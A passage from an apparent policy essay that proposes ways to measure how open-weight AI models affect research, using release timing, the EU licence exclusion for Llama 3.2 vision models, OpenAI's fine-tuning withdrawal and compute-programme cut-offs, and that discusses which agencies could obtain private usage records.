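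The unaffected topics should also have grown at a similar rate before the release, and such topics may be hard to find in a field that changes as fast as AI. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) estimates how many extra mathematics preprints appeared in 2026 by comparing mathematics with a weighted mix of other fields. The weights are chosen so that the mix matches the growth of mathematics from 2018 to 2025. The same approach would work for interpretability research. The paper also warns that one preprint can appear in several of an archive's lists, because authors can list it under more than one field. Interpretability papers often appear under both machine learning and language processing, so adding those lists together would count them twice.

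AI writing tools also bias any count of papers after 2022. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates that these tools added roughly 0.46 papers per researcher in the social and behavioural sciences in 2025. If people who study models' internals adopted the tools sooner than people who study chatbot users, the calculation would wrongly attribute some of the extra papers to open weights.

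### Comparing people with and without access

Licences that exclude a region offer a comparison closer to the mouse agreements. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence barred individuals and companies based in the European Union from using the models that can read images, but allowed them to use the text-only ones. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland could use both. Suppose that in the following year, the number of papers on modifying image-reading models grew by 30 per cent in the EU and 40 per cent in the other two countries, while the number on text models grew by 25 and 30 per cent. The EU would have fallen behind by 10 percentage points on images and 5 on text. Subtracting the text gap, which can't be due to the licence, from the image gap leaves 5 points that might be.

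The effect was probably small, because European researchers could ignore the licence, work with a partner abroad or use a substitute such as Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. A government would still benefit from measuring it, since a small effect would suggest that losing one company's model does little harm while others are available.

Changes to an API can show what people do when closed access ends. OpenAI's withdrawal of its fine-tuning service is a particularly good opportunity to study this, because inactive customers lost access in July 2026, while active ones keep it until January 2027. An agency could find out how many of the barred research groups dropped their projects, moved to another company's service or switched to open weights. Active customers differ from inactive ones, so the fairest comparison is between groups just inside and just outside the 60-day limit on inactivity. Because some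 customers may have sent a single request to stay inside the limit, the agency should classify customers by their activity before OpenAI announced the rule.

For public computing programmes, the natural comparison is between applicants who scored just above the cut-off and those who scored just below it. If the cut-off is 70 points, a group that scored 71 is probably no better than one that scored 69, but only the first gets the chips. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. The comparison would show how much compute adds for groups that already have open weights, especially if the programme recorded which models applicants planned to use.

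Few applicants will be that close to the cutoff. With 30 groups on each side and a typical spread of two papers per group, the margin of error would be about one paper either way, which could easily hide a useful effect. Researchers would have to pool results from several rounds or several countries' programmes. The programme could also make the comparison fairer, at almost no cost, by holding a lottery among borderline applicants, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does for some grants.

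| Study design | Outcome measure | Comparison group | Data source | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics before and after a release | Papers on topics that need weights | Topics that need only a model's answers | Public databases of papers, plus a sample read by hand | Other events raise interest in one group of topics |
| Licence that excludes a region | Papers that modify the excluded models or their rivals | Researchers in nearby countries; models the licence allows | Databases of papers with authors' addresses | Excluded researchers ignore the licence or use substitutes |
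| Change to an API | Projects dropped, delayed or moved to open weights | Customers who kept access | Developer's customer records and a survey | Customers who kept access were more active already |
| Cut-off for public compute | Papers, code and models over several years | Applicants just below the cut-off | Programme's scores and later publications | Few applicants near the cut-off; some find chips elsewhere |

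Each study should follow its subjects for at least three or four years, because the effect of the mouse agreements grew slowly. Given what happened with Qwen, the outcome should also include a measure of whether the findings held up.

### Why downloads and citations mislead

Download counts are an unreliable measure of research use, although they are public and constantly updated. Automated systems inflate them, and they also miss much of the use. A group that saves a model once and experiments on it for three years counts as one download, and a group that rents K3 from a hosting company doesn't count at all. Download counts also don't show whether somebody edited a model's activations or only asked it questions that a closed model could have answered.

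Citations could measure how much engineered mice were used because biologists cite the original article when they use the animal. AI researchers do this less consistently. They cite models that they only mention, and they use models without citing the technical report. A raw citation count for Llama or Qwen also can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of quality, since better models get more citations. Murray's group could separate the two because the same mice became more open without becoming any better.

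### Records that companies hold

Any science agency could carry out the topic and licence studies with public data. An agency that runs a computing programme, such as the US National Science Foundation with NAIRR, already has the applicants' scores and could require applicants to report later publications.

The most useful of the other records are private. Hugging Face can see which accounts download a model and when. Cloud companies know who rents enough chips to run the largest models. Developers like OpenAI know which universities use their APIs and what those universities stop doing when a service closes. No public source covers companies' unpublished research on open models.

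A national statistics office is best placed to ask about companies' unpublished research. The US Census Bureau already runs compulsory business surveys and must keep the answers confidential. It could ask whether a company's research staff modify open-weight models, and what they would use if they couldn't. It could also match download records with research grants and publish only totals. Companies would probably accept this more readily than handing names to a regulator.

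A competition or consumer authority has the strongest powers to obtain API records. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to provide information for a study even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law, as it did in 2024 with AI developers and their cloud partners. Government AI testing bodies, such as CAISI and AISI, depend more on cooperation, but they have regular contact with developers. They could ask how many outside researchers requested access to activations or weights, and how many the developer refused. Somebody would need to ask OpenAI to preserve the relevant customer records from its fine-tuning service before it shuts the service down in January.
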